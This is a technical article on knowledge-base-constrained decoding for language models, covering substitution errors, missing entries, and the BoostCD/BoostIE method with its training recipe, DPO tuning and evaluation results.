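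Gaps in Wikidata cannot explain all the missing answers. To count the films Boyle has directed, the model must quote each one and recognise when it has finished. On Mintaka's superlative questions, such as which team has won the most titles, Llama was correct only 14.3% of the time. Each fact is also stored from subject to object, so a model that knows only the object cannot look up the subject. Pozzi and colleagues stored the Bank facts in both directions, but half of the answers ReFactX gave on that set were still wrong. Those questions came from the same company data as the tree, so the errors probably came from finding and combining facts, not from gaps in the data.

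ReFactX is meant to reply that it doesn't know when the correct answer is not listed. But this instruction appears only in the prompt, and the final answer is free text, so the model can still give an unlisted answer from memory.

### The rule that no proof means no

The prompt makes an exception for questions about whether an event happened. If the model finds no proof of the event, it "can assume that event didn't happen".

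When information is missing from Wikidata, the wording of a question can determine whether a model gives no answer or a wrong one. Suppose Wikidata has no information about Carol Dollard. A model that follows the prompt replies "I don't know" when asked who employed her, but it may falsely reply "No" when asked whether she ever worked for PepsiCo.

How often the rule fails depends on two numbers. Let q be the share of such questions whose true answer is yes, and s the share of those for which the model finds a stored proof. If the model never mistakes an unrelated fact for proof, the share of its "no" answers that are wrong is

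q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q)

If q is 0.5 and the model finds proof of 90% of the real events (s = 0.9), one in eleven of its "no" answers is wrong. If it finds proof of only half of them (s = 0.5), one in three is wrong. Gaps in the knowledge base and failed searches both lower s.

Pozzi and colleagues do not report results with and without this rule. Llama's precision on the yes-or-no questions in Bank was 77.8%, but those questions cannot test the rule. Their answers come from the same graph as the tree, so any ownership link missing from the graph counts as false. The rule suits a register that an organisation keeps complete, such as a list of its current account holders, but it suits Wikidata poorly because many people are missing from it. It would be safer to instruct the model to reply that it found no record.

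### Constraining the evidence but not the answer

In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, the constraint applies only to the chains of stored facts. A second, general model reads up to ten of these chains and answers without the constraint. With GPT-4o-mini as the general model, Luo and colleagues report at least one right answer for 92.2% of the questions in WebQSP and 75.8% in CWQ, a harder set whose questions need more steps.

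Without the constraint, the share of questions with a right answer fell on WebQSP but hardly changed on CWQ. Only 62.4% of the right answers on WebQSP and 48.1% on CWQ came with a chain that exists in the graph, compared with 100% with the constraint. On CWQ, then, the constraint made answers easier to check but not more accurate.

When asked where the American footballer JaMarcus Russell is from, the unconstrained model wrote a chain that gave his birthplace as Tampa, but then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". The model can therefore answer from memory even when the evidence supports a different answer, and it can give a true but unlisted answer in the same way.

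A system restricted to a knowledge graph often will not decline when the graph lacks the answer. Luo and colleagues give the example of a question about who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*. The graph does not record the actor, William Roache. The system answered "Ken Barlow", having followed a chain from the programme to its creator and from him to Ken Barlow, a character he created. Every fact in the chain is true, so a user who checks it against the graph will find no error, even though the answer is wrong.

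Luo and colleagues did not test their system with facts deleted. The closest evidence comes from RoG, an earlier system by the same lead author that finds chains without a hard constraint. In results that El Khatib and Difallah collected, deleting 40% of the facts needed for the answers lowered RoG's accuracy from 88.6% to 78.2% on WebQSP and from 66.1% to 54.2% on CWQ. Graph-constrained Reasoning also cannot follow a missing link, so a similar loss seems likely.

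The limit on chain length is also hard to raise. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) tested the system with chains of at most two facts because longer ones took too much computation.

### Guessing the missing links

El Khatib and Difallah designed Explore-over-Graph for incomplete graphs. The system splits a question into smaller ones and moves from entity to entity. At each entity, it considers the relations stored in the graph and those that entities of the same type usually have. For example, a person usually has a birthplace, so the system considers that relation even if the graph doesn't record a birthplace for this person.

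The system uses a separate model to find where a missing link might lead. This model, trained on the graph, represents entities and relations as vectors and scores how plausible each entity is as the other end of the link. A language model then chooses among the highest-scoring candidates and decides whether to continue or answer.

The next table gives accuracy with different shares of the needed facts deleted. El Khatib and Difallah tested 80% deletion only with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

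| Language model | Questions | No graph | Complete graph | 40% deleted | 80% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WebQSP | 76.0% | 83.7% | 77.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | CWQ | 54.1% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | WebQSP | 79.1% | 87.3% | 83.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | CWQ | 74.0% | 80.5% | 75.9% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | WebQSP | 80.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | not tested |
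| Claude Opus 4.8 | CWQ | 62.8% | 77.6% | 68.8% | not tested |

With 40% of its facts deleted, the graph still helped every model, though GPT-3.5 Turbo gained less than two points. With 80% deleted, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better without the graph. Guessing links helped more when the graph had gaps: removing this step lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on WebQSP from 77.6% to 62.0% at 40% deletion, and from 83.7% to 76.2% on the complete graph.

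The guesses become less reliable as the graph loses facts. When El Khatib and Difallah tested the first step on its own, the right entity ranked second on average with the complete graph, 15th with 40% of its facts deleted, and 51st with 80% deleted. At 80% deletion, 93% of the system's wrong answers on WebQSP were to questions for which it never retrieved the right answer.

The system can propose only entities that are already in the graph. It can restore a missing link between Ken Barlow and William Roache if both have entries, but it cannot suggest Carol Dollard, who has none. Its chains can contain guesses as well as stored facts, so they lack the guarantee that Luo and colleagues' chains have. A team using this design should mark the guessed links.

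A guessed link can be correct and still have no source, so *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) measures correctness and support separately. It counts how many added facts match the deleted ones and how many follow strictly from a passage of text. A database that requires a citation for every entry needs both counts.

How much a gap affects accuracy also depends on where it is. *MissDiag* (2026) compared several kinds of question-answering system and found that removing facts next to the answer lowered accuracy most consistently, while removing context around the starting point sometimes made no difference or even helped.

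How a system reads the graph also affects how much accuracy it loses when links are missing. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) removed 5% to 25% of the links. Systems that follow links one at a time lost much more accuracy than one that gives the language model a numerical summary of the surrounding graph, probably because one missing link can end a search but only slightly changes a summary.

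### Generating freely and checking afterwards

In the next design, the model generates answers without the constraint, and software then compares each one with the knowledge base. How the software classifies an answer that is not in the knowledge base depends on which of two assumptions the builder makes.

The closed-world assumption treats anything not stored as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. An airline can use the closed-world assumption for its passenger list, because anyone missing from the list has no seat on the flight. Wikidata requires the open-world assumption, because most true facts about most people are missing from it. ReFactX follows the closed-world assumption in its rule about unproved events and the open-world assumption in its "I don't know" instruction.

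Four outputs from earlier examples show the difference:

| Free output | What the knowledge base stores | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danny Boyle was born on 20 October 1956 | the same date | true | supported |
| Danny Boyle was born on 15 September 1960 | a different date | false | contradicted |
| Carol Dollard worked for PepsiCo | nothing about her | false | unknown |
| Carol Dollard appears in the "Gladwell Encyclopedic Dictionary" | nothing about her | false | unknown |

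The closed-world check rejects both the true statement about Carol Dollard and the invented one. The open-world check keeps both, because the knowledge base contains nothing that distinguishes them. To reject the wrong birth date, the open-world check also needs a rule that a person has only one birth date. A rule like this could not be used to reject a wrong employer, because a person can have several employers.

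Kitzelmann (2026), in *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA*, built a check with three values: satisfied, violated and unknown. The software derives conditions from the question, tests every candidate answer against them, and removes only candidates that violate one. For the question "Which compounds treat disease D but do not cause side effect S?", there are three conditions:

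| Condition | Satisfied | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate is a compound | its recorded type is "compound" | any other case | never |
| It treats D | the graph stores this link | never | the graph lacks the link |
| It does not cause S | never | the graph stores that it causes S | the graph lacks the link |

Kitzelmann tested this on Hetionet, a graph of biomedical facts, using a mix of right and wrong answers. For questions that asked only which compounds treat a disease, the check raised precision from 0.66 to 0.70. For questions that also excluded a side effect, it raised precision from 0.17 to 0.62. The gain was larger there because the check could also reject compounds recorded as having that side effect. For the treatment-only questions, it could reject only candidates of the wrong type, since a missing treatment link never counts against a candidate (see the middle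 column of the table).

With 10% of the relevant links deleted, precision on the harder questions was 0.53 because some of the recorded side effects were missing. Recall stayed at 1.00 in every test because the experiment was designed so that every right answer was among the candidates and violated none of the conditions. The candidates were simulated, so the results do not show how the check would perform on a language model's real answers.

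The software also ranks the remaining candidates by support, the share of the type and treatment conditions that they satisfy. A compound with no treatment link to the disease in the graph meets only the type condition and scores 0.5, whether or not it treats the disease. The ranking therefore favours stored answers but cannot separate true unlisted answers from false ones. The design is useful only if the team has time to check the unlisted answers against another source.

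The type condition needs a change before a team uses it on names outside the graph, because Kitzelmann assumes that every candidate has an entry. Carol Dollard has none, so the software would treat the condition "is a person" as violated and reject her. Returning "unknown" for entities with no recorded type would avoid this.

### Replacing the ban with a score

A soft constraint makes unsupported text less likely but does not forbid it. In a simple version, the software multiplies the probability of any token that leaves the prefix tree by a factor from 0 to 1. A factor of 0 gives the hard constraint, and a factor of 1 gives no constraint. Once the model has left the tree, it can finish the name without further penalties.

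In the invented Carol example, the model gives "Dollard" 485 times the probability of "Douglas". With b = 0.01, greedy search can leave the tree only if the unlisted word is more than 100 times as probable, so it writes "Dollard". With b = 0.001, it writes "Douglas". A labelled sample can show which value of b works best.

But no value of b can separate true names from invented ones. A factor of 0.01 would also let through "Slaughter (poker)" if the model rated "poker" more than 100 times as likely as "band". The method helps only as far as the model is more confident about real names than about invented ones.

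Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, used a trained score instead of a fixed penalty. Their system looks for the text y with the highest value of

p(y | x) × f(y, k)

Here k is a reference text, and f is a classifier's estimate of the probability that k supports y. Before choosing each token, the system explores several continuations, scores them, and picks the token that the search visited most often.

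The classifier has to judge unfinished sentences. Choi and colleagues trained it to mark every token before the first unsupported one as supported, and every token from that point on as unsupported. They made many of the training examples by cutting a good reply short and having a language model finish it while given the wrong reference text. The classifier thus learns to find where the text first goes wrong, so the search can turn back before more errors follow.

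They tested the method on conversations about Wikipedia topics, using Flan-T5 XL, a small model by today's standards. An automatic measure of how well the reference text supported the replies rose from 75.7 to 91.8 out of 100, while a measure of naturalness fell from 71.7 to 62.3. Human raters, using a three-point scale, also scored the replies higher for support, with the average rising from 1.95 to 2.37, but their average score for fluency rose too, from 2.64 to 2.92.

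The replies were better supported, but some still contained unsupported claims, and no setting of the score can rule them out. Outputs are also no longer guaranteed to be on the list. SHIM also adjusts the model's probabilities, but it keeps the mask and therefore the guarantee.

Choi and colleagues always gave the system the right reference text, so their results do not show what happens when that text is incomplete. The classifier would probably give a low score to a true fact that the text leaves out, and the system would output the fact only if the language model gave it a much higher probability than the alternatives.

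### The designs side by side

| Design | What must come from the knowledge base | Typical failure | A true unlisted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIL option | every answer except NIL | NIL when the right answer is listed | dropped, or flagged if the system keeps the original words |
| Constrained quotations (ReFactX) | each quoted fact | no answer to a question the model could have answered, or a false "no" | dropped if the model follows the prompt |
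| Constrained evidence (Graph-constrained Reasoning) | each chain of facts | a true chain followed by a wrong answer | let through if the answering model supplies it from memory |
| Guessed links (Explore-over-Graph) | the entities in each chain, but not every link | a plausible but wrong link | let through if the entities are listed and the system guesses the link, or if the model answers from memory |
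| Free output with a three-valued check | nothing | an invented answer kept as "unknown" | flagged as unknown |
| Score instead of a ban (KCTS) | nothing | an unsupported claim that the model strongly prefers | let through if the model prefers it strongly enough |

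## Training a second model on the constrained and unconstrained outputs

Šakota and West's remedy for substitution errors, Boosted Constrained Decoding (BoostCD), keeps the constraint and adds a second model to correct the result. A base model processes each text twice, once with the constraint and once without it. The second model, called the boosted model, then generates the final output from the text and both earlier outputs. Its training examples omit every fact about an unlisted entity, so it learns to remove Carol Douglas from the output but not to restore Carol Dollard.

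### The two phases

Let x be the text, y_u the unconstrained output, y_c the constrained output and y the final output.

- Phase 1: the base model turns x into y_u without the constraint and into y_c with it.
- Phase 2: the boosted model turns (x, y_u, y_c) into y.

Both outputs are plain text with markers around the parts of each triplet, as in GenIE, and the triplets are in the order they appear in the source text. The boosted model can therefore be an ordinary language model that takes both outputs as part of its input.

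Šakota and West illustrate the phases with a shortened version of the PepsiCo passage: "Carol Dollard works in development at PepsiCo, the company behind Pepsi."

| | Carol Dollard's job | PepsiCo's product |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained output | (Carol Dollard, employer, PepsiCo) | (PepsiCo, produces, Pepsi) |
| Constrained output | (Carol Douglas, employer, PepsiCo) | (PepsiCo, product or material produced, Pepsi) |
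| Final output | nothing | (PepsiCo, product or material produced, Pepsi) |

The boosted model should drop both triplets about the job but keep the constrained triplet about the product, where the constraint has only corrected the relation name.

The example simplifies the real case. With the full Wikipedia passage, the unconstrained output already had the proper relation name, so the constraint had no error to correct.

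The boosted model can write its output with or without the constraint, but only the constraint guarantees that every name is listed. If the boosted model began to write "Carol", the constraint could in principle cause a new substitution, but the model's training makes it more likely to leave the fact out. Šakota and West therefore suspect that the constraint in the final step mostly filters out triplets with missing entities instead of replacing the names.

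### Why disagreement is informative

The boosted model never reads the knowledge base. Of the two outputs, only the constrained one depends on it, so the differences between them are the model's only evidence of what is currently listed.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Same triplet in both outputs | everything in it is listed | keep it if the text supports it |
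| Entity only in the unconstrained output | the entity is unlisted, or has a different name in the knowledge base | drop the triplet, or use the listed name |
| Entity only in the constrained output | a substitute, or the proper name of an entity in the text | drop the triplet, or keep it |
| Same entities, different relation | the unconstrained relation name is not in the knowledge base | use the constrained version |

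The boosted model learns whatever patterns help it predict the target, so nobody programs these rules in. They are the patterns that the PepsiCo example suggests.

The second and third rows each have two possible explanations, and the boosted model must choose between them. If the unconstrained output has "UK" and the constrained one has "United Kingdom", the disagreement looks much like the one between Dollard and Douglas, but here the constrained name is correct. The base model learned to write Wikipedia titles, so it will often produce "United Kingdom" in both modes, but it may not do the same for rarer abbreviations and aliases. Šakota and West acknowledge that a small model without outside knowledge cannot tell an unfamiliar alias from an unlisted entity, and suggest that a large language model might do better.

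Agreement between the two outputs is weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from the same model and can share its mistakes. For example, the model may use the relation "location" for a place on Lake Ontario when "located in or next to body of water" fits better. If the base model regularly makes an error like this, the boosted model can learn from the targets to correct it. The boosted model also reads the text, so it could add a listed fact that is missing from both outputs.

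### Building the training data

All the training texts come from Wiki-cIE Code, the synthetic dataset in which every fact is listed. It has about 1.8 million samples. The recipe has four steps:

1. Train the base model on 300,000 samples, with their targets unchanged.
2. Take another 100,000 samples and alter a random 40% of them as in the entity-removal test, deleting up to three entities from the knowledge base and their triplets from the target.
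3. Run the base model twice on each of the 100,000 texts. The constrained pass uses the knowledge base as altered for that text.
4. Train the boosted model to write the target when given the text and the two outputs.

Complete targets for the base model matter for comparing the two outputs too. If the model dropped facts at random, it would be hard to tell why a triplet was missing, and the comparison would be much less useful.

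Step 3 can reuse the same prefix tree for every text by deleting the removed names before the constrained pass and restoring them afterwards.

An invented example is the text "Danny Boyle, who was born in Radcliffe, directed Dev Patel in *Slumdog Millionaire*." The table shows what the boosted model might receive when step 2 leaves the text unchanged and when it removes Danny Boyle.

| | Knowledge base unchanged | Danny Boyle removed |
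|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained output | director: Danny Boyle; his birthplace: Radcliffe; cast member: Dev Patel | the same |
| Constrained output | the same | director: Danny Elfman; his birthplace: Radcliffe; cast member: Dev Patel |
| Target | all three facts | cast member: Dev Patel |

Removing one entity deletes two of the three facts. In some samples it deletes all the facts, leaving an empty target. The boosted model is therefore sometimes trained to return nothing, which the base model never is.

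### What the target teaches

In the right-hand column, the unconstrained output contains two true triplets about Danny Boyle that are missing from the target. Training lowers the probability of writing these as well as the false ones about Danny Elfman. The boosted model learns to leave out a true fact whenever one of its entities is unlisted.

This is the correct behaviour for closed information extraction, but more data or a larger model would not recover the missing facts, because a boosted model that matched its targets perfectly would omit all of them.

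A team that wants those facts would have to change the target, for example by keeping the triplets about removed entities, adding a label such as NIL next to the original name, and allowing that label in the final step. Šakota and West did not try this. A simpler option is to save the unconstrained output, which the system produces anyway, and have a person review the triplets that the boosted model dropped.

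### Changing the knowledge base without retraining

The removals also stop the boosted model from memorising which entities are listed. Danny Boyle may be missing from the list for one training text and on it for the next. A model that had learned "Danny Boyle is listed" would write two unwanted triplets for the first text, and one that had learned the opposite would omit two correct triplets for the second. Comparing the constrained and unconstrained outputs gives the right answer for both texts, so training favours comparing them.

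An operator can therefore update the prefix tree without changing either model. If someone adds Carol Dollard to the knowledge base, the constraint no longer blocks her name. Both outputs should then contain the triplet about her job, and the boosted model should keep it.

Three features of the training data limit how far this flexibility is likely to reach:

- Šakota and West removed only entities. The boosted model has never met a relation that disappeared, so a new set of relations would be a harder test.
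- Most entities stay listed in most samples, which may teach the boosted model to presume that a name is listed. A team with low coverage could alter more than 40% of the samples, though Šakota and West report results for that share only.
- Every removed entity has a Wikipedia title, and the base model may have seen it during its own training. It may handle a truly unlisted name less cleanly, as when it invented "Slaughter (poker)", and the boosted model has had no practice with such cases.

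### Size, training time and running cost

Both models are copies of Flan-T5 base, an open Google model with about 250 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Šakota and West trained them on a single Titan X graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The last column describes the preference tuning explained at the end of this section.

| | Base model | Boosted model | Preference tuning |
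|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 300,000 | 100,000 | about 600 |
| Samples per step | 80 | 80 | 2 |
| Length of training | up to 10,000 steps | up to 10,000 steps | 5 passes over the data |
| Learning rate | 0.0003, falling to 0.00003 | the same | 0.00005 |
| Time | about 24 hours | about 16 hours | about 20 minutes |

Ten thousand training steps cover 800,000 samples, which is at most 2.7 passes through the base model's data and eight through the boosted model's. Step 3 of the recipe also takes 200,000 runs of the base model, which the times in the table may not include.

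The system's published code covers training, inference and evaluation, and supports training on custom data, according to C4DT's *BoostCD*, a project page at the Swiss university EPFL.

Processing each text takes three model runs, two of the base model and one of the boosted model. The two base model runs can happen in parallel, so the delay is closer to that of two runs. Šakota and West used beam search with ten beams for all three runs. They point out that three runs of such small models still take less compute than one run of a large language model. That comparison would be different if the base model were already large.

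### Closer to stacking than to boosting

BoostCD takes its name from boosting, which combines several weak models into a strong one. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) proved that this is possible for any method that does slightly better than guessing. His procedure trains three models in turn: the first on ordinary examples, the second on a mixture in which the first model is right only half the time, and the third only on examples where the first two disagree. The three then vote. If each model has an error rate of a on its own examples, the vote's error rate is at most 3a² − 2a³, which is 21.6% when a is 30%. Repeating the procedure lowers the error further.

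Schapire's procedure uses disagreement to select training examples, whereas BoostCD's boosted model trains on all 100,000 samples and receives the disagreement as part of its input. BoostCD also does not use a vote. A vote between "Carol Dollard" and "Carol Douglas" could only choose one of them, and the correct output contains neither. *Mentored Decoding* (2026) stays closer to the classical idea, applying boosting to language models by combining the probabilities that several models assign to the next token.

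Stacking is a better description of BoostCD. In stacking, one or more lower models make predictions for examples they did not train on, and a higher model learns to turn those predictions into the correct answer. Wolpert's *Stacked Generalization* (1992) describes using stacking to correct a single model's errors, giving the higher model the original input too, and adding more levels. BoostCD does the first two. Šakota and West stopped at one level because they found it sufficient, but they note that others could add more. BoostCD is new in taking both predictions from a single model, which decodes with and without a constraint.

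The literature on stacking explains why the boosted model needs its own 100,000 samples. A base model makes fewer mistakes on texts it was trained on, so a boosted model trained on those same texts would learn to rely on it too heavily. Many stacking systems avoid this with cross-validation. They split the data into parts, train the base model on all parts but one, collect its predictions for the remaining part, and repeat until every part has predictions. *Ensemble Deep Learning Approaches for AI-Altered Video Detection* (2026) describes a single held-out set, like BoostCD's, as simpler but somewhat less robust. Cross-validation would let the boosted model learn from all 400,000 samples, but it would require training several base models for about a day each.

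Stacking research also suggests that the second model may do better with probabilities than with answers alone. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (Ting and Witten, 2011) compared these two kinds of input, taken from a set of lower models, on ten classification datasets. The best version with probabilities beat the best single lower model on nine datasets and tied on the tenth. The best version with answers alone beat the best single lower model on seven but did significantly worse on two.

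BoostCD passes only the text of the two outputs to the boosted model, so the input doesn't show whether the base model gave "Douglas" a very low probability before the constraint forced the choice. Including the original probabilities might help the boosted model distinguish substitutes from aliases. The evidence for this is indirect, because Ting and Witten studied small classifiers, not text generation.

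### Preference tuning on real text

Synthetic texts are cleaner and less detailed than real ones. Šakota and West trained a classifier to tell Wiki-cIE Code from ordinary Wikipedia passages, and it was right 98.27% of the time. They had no complete target triplets for real text, so they used direct preference optimization (DPO) to adapt the boosted model to it. DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, one preferred and one rejected.

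Earlier methods used such pairs to train a separate reward model, which scores outputs, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss function can replace both stages. It compares the model in training, p, with a frozen copy of the starting model, p_ref, and defines the reward of an output y as

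r(y) = β × log( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) )

The reward is positive if training has made y more probable and negative if it has made y less probable. For a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. That value is the probability that y_w is the better output, calculated from the model's implicit rewards. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect training the most.

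The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. Šakota and West used 0.1. At the start, p equals p_ref, both rewards are zero, and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l, the rewards differ by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and σ rises only to 0.53. With β this small, the loss keeps widening the gap between the two probabilities long after y_w has become more probable than y_l.

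The pairs came from REBEL, whose texts are the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Šakota and West used their classifier to pick the texts most like ordinary Wikipedia prose. For each text, they ran GenIE and SynthIE with the constraint on and had GPT-4 choose the better output. They discarded the text if neither output was good, which probably removed many of the harder texts. About 600 pairs remained for training and 100 for validation. Both candidates came from constrained models, so no preferred output could contain an unlisted entity, and this stage doesn't teach the boosted model to restore missing facts either.

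Outputs from two older, weaker systems could improve a newer one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO can learn from the difference between two outputs even if neither is better than what the model already writes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, on pairs of answers from weaker models. Imitating the preferred answers lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that the effect also holds for reasoning tasks.

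The same research shows that DPO can overshoot. Geng and colleagues took a model that wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. After training, it wrote 81.1 per answer. If GPT-4 tended to choose the shorter list of triplets, the boosted model could learn to extract too few. Comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected outputs before training would help detect this risk.

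DPO can also make the preferred output less probable, because the loss falls whenever the gap in probability between the two outputs widens, even if both become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" and saw the probability of "No" drop from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. The problem is worst when the model represents the two outputs in similar ways, which could easily happen with two lists that share most of their triplets. Razin and colleagues reduced the damage by measuring this similarity and removing the most similar pairs. Measures based on shared tokens did not identify the harmful pairs accurately, so counting shared triplets may not be enough. A team can at least track the probability of the preferred outputs in the validation set and stop tuning if it falls sharply.

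## What the learned correction repairs and what it leaves out

Šakota and West applied BoostCD to closed information extraction and called the result BoostIE. In their tests, it removed most substitution errors but left about as many texts with incomplete sets of facts as before. They compared it with SynthIE, a single model the same size as each of BoostIE's two and trained on the same 400,000 samples. They also compared it with ReLiK, which retrieves from the knowledge base the entities and relations that seem most relevant to a text, then matches each one to a stretch of the text instead of writing names token by token.

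### Results on synthetic text

The largest test uses the same 10,000 synthetic texts as the entity-removal experiment, in which Šakota and West altered 40% of the texts. The table gives micro scores in percent, with the constraint applied in BoostIE's final step.

| Texts | BoostIE precision | BoostIE recall | BoostIE F1 | SynthIE F1 | ReLiK F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.23 | 48.24 | 52.35 | 35.30 | 21.79 |
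| Untouched | 63.91 | 48.79 | 55.33 | 42.56 | 22.89 |
| Altered | 38.69 | 45.99 | 42.02 | 20.31 | 17.77 |

The margins of error are below two points, so BoostIE's lead is clear. ReLiK's scores mean little here because its developers trained it on REBEL, whose texts are very different. BoostIE also has a higher macro F1 than SynthIE (48.81 against 36.25) and beats it on both rare and common relations.

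Missing entries still hurt BoostIE, whose precision is 25 points lower on altered texts than on untouched ones. Part of this fall is unavoidable, because the altered texts have fewer correct answers to find. Counts show how large that part is. SynthIE's scores imply that the altered texts kept about a third of their reference facts. For every 100 facts that the texts originally stated, the constrained models therefore wrote roughly:

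| Texts and model | Triplets written | Correct and listed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, SynthIE | 86 | 40 | 47 |
| Untouched, BoostIE | 76 | 49 | 28 |
| Altered, SynthIE | 100 | 14 | 86 |
| Altered, BoostIE | 40 | 15 | 24 |

(Rounding makes some rows differ by one.)

On the altered texts, a perfect system would produce 33 triplets. SynthIE produced three times as many, and BoostIE produced 40, of which 24 were wrong. If BoostIE's errors had fallen in proportion to the number of listed facts, it would have made about nine. The other 15 or so probably still result from the missing entries, and include substitutes that the boosted model failed to detect.

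BoostIE found only 15 of the 100 facts that the altered texts originally stated. SynthIE without the constraint found 35, of which 23 involved deleted entities. The learned correction makes the output much cleaner than ordinary constrained decoding does, but it doesn't recover the lost facts.

In BoostIE's final step, the constraint mostly removed triplets, as Šakota and West suspected. On the altered texts, the boosted model wrote about 46 triplets without the constraint and 40 with it, and in both cases 15 were correct and listed. In SynthIE, the constraint instead raised the number of triplets from 76 to 100.

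### Gains where nothing was missing

BoostIE's F1 is 12.8 points above SynthIE's even on untouched texts, where every entity is listed, so missing entries cannot explain that gain. BoostIE made two separate improvements. With counts weighted by the test's 60:40 mix of texts, about two thirds of the wrong triplets it avoided were in altered texts, but nearly nine tenths of the extra correct triplets it found were in untouched texts.

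Šakota and West think that the boosted model also corrects the base model's regular mistakes. This is plausible, but the improvement might have a simpler explanation, since BoostIE has twice as many parameters as SynthIE and its second model reads the text again with two drafts to work from. A second model that received only one draft might also do better than SynthIE.

To settle whether the boosted model works by comparing the two outputs, a team could train one version on the text and the constrained output, another on the text and the unconstrained output, and measure how far each falls short of the full system. Šakota and West report no such test. Even on altered texts, the boosted model may not need both outputs to detect a substitute, because the passage it receives does not contain "Carol Douglas". The results are good evidence that the whole procedure works, but weaker evidence that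 it works by comparing the two outputs.

### Results on Wikipedia passages

On 50 Wikipedia passages, SynthIE's micro F1 was only 8.76. The other models scored:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoostIE with preference tuning (DPO) | 48.89 ± 18.16 | 27.76 ± 11.78 | 34.93 ± 11.97 | 20.87 ± 4.13 |
| ReLiK | 25.88 ± 18.38 | 22.58 ± 15.33 | 23.99 ± 16.38 | 8.33 ± 1.35 |
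| BoostIE without DPO | 22.68 ± 11.85 | 17.38 ± 11.02 | 19.33 ± 10.12 | 13.49 ± 2.77 |

With DPO, BoostIE is clearly better than SynthIE. It leads ReLiK by 10.9 points in micro F1, but the 95% interval for that difference is about ±20 points if the two scores are independent, so the test doesn't show which is better. Its lead in macro F1 is larger than the margin of error, but many relations can occur only once or twice in 50 short passages, so a few triplets can change macro F1 a lot.

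DPO made almost no difference on synthetic text, where F1 went from 52.35 to 52.28. On Wikipedia, it raised F1 by 15.6 points, which is about the size of the margin of error. The roughly 600 preference pairs may therefore account for more of BoostIE's final score on real text than the boosting does. Šakota and West did not give SynthIE the same tuning. A single tuned model might come close to BoostIE's score at a third of the running cost, so it is worth trying first.

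### Substitutions fall and omissions do not

The table gives the share of Wikipedia passages with at least one error of each kind.

| Error | SynthIE | ReLiK | BoostIE | BoostIE with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity mistaken for one with a similar name | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Triplets unrelated to the text | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Wrong facts about the right entities | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
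| Triplets all centred on one entity | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Incomplete set of triplets | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The fall in unrelated triplets is the strongest result, because it is far larger than chance would explain. Mistaken identities like Carol Douglas's disappeared, but SynthIE had made this error in only four or five passages. Finding none in 50 passages is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

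Incomplete sets were about equally common in every model's output. Šakota and West attribute this to the gap between synthetic and real text and to the tuning data. Some of the preferred outputs came from GenIE, which often leaves out facts because its own training data does.

The figures for incomplete sets probably understate how many facts are missing. BoostIE with DPO found only 28% of the correct triplets in the pooled reference, yet annotators marked only 38% of its outputs as incomplete. Either most of the missing facts came from a few passages, or the annotators applied a looser standard when they classified errors. They may also have ignored missing unlisted facts, which the constraint prevents BoostIE from producing.

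ReLiK has a weakness that these categories do not cover. Šakota and West changed "is" to "is not" in some synthetic texts. In one example, the changed text said that *Groovin' Blue* was not an album by Curtis Amy, but ReLiK still named Amy as the performer. Without the constraint, SynthIE sometimes returned nothing for such sentences, though it also made mistakes. The paper gives only examples, not an error rate, and does not include BoostIE in this test.

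### Limits of the method and its tests

Šakota and West concede that BoostIE may mistake an unfamiliar alias or acronym for an unlisted entity and drop a fact that the knowledge base could have stored. They informally tried GPT-4o, whose wider knowledge might help. The prompt included a list of entities that other models had proposed, draft triplets from SynthIE, and a request to explain each choice.

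For the PepsiCo passage, GPT-4o returned only the triplet about Pepsi, which is what closed information extraction requires. It did worse on a passage about the U.S. Bank Tower in California, where it made up a relation called "roof height comparison". A filter that dropped any triplet with an entity outside the proposed list then deleted the tower's location in California but kept the made-up relation. Filtering by entity name is not enough, and these few examples don't show how often such a system succeeds.

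The BoostCD paper also acknowledges that BoostIE struggles with passages that describe many entities, because its synthetic training texts usually concern one or two central ones. The paper calls BoostIE's scores on Wikipedia "still far from perfect", and Wikipedia is tidier than most text that a company would process. Each input needs three model runs. The paper suggests using BoostCD for parsing, code and JSON, but tests it only on extraction.

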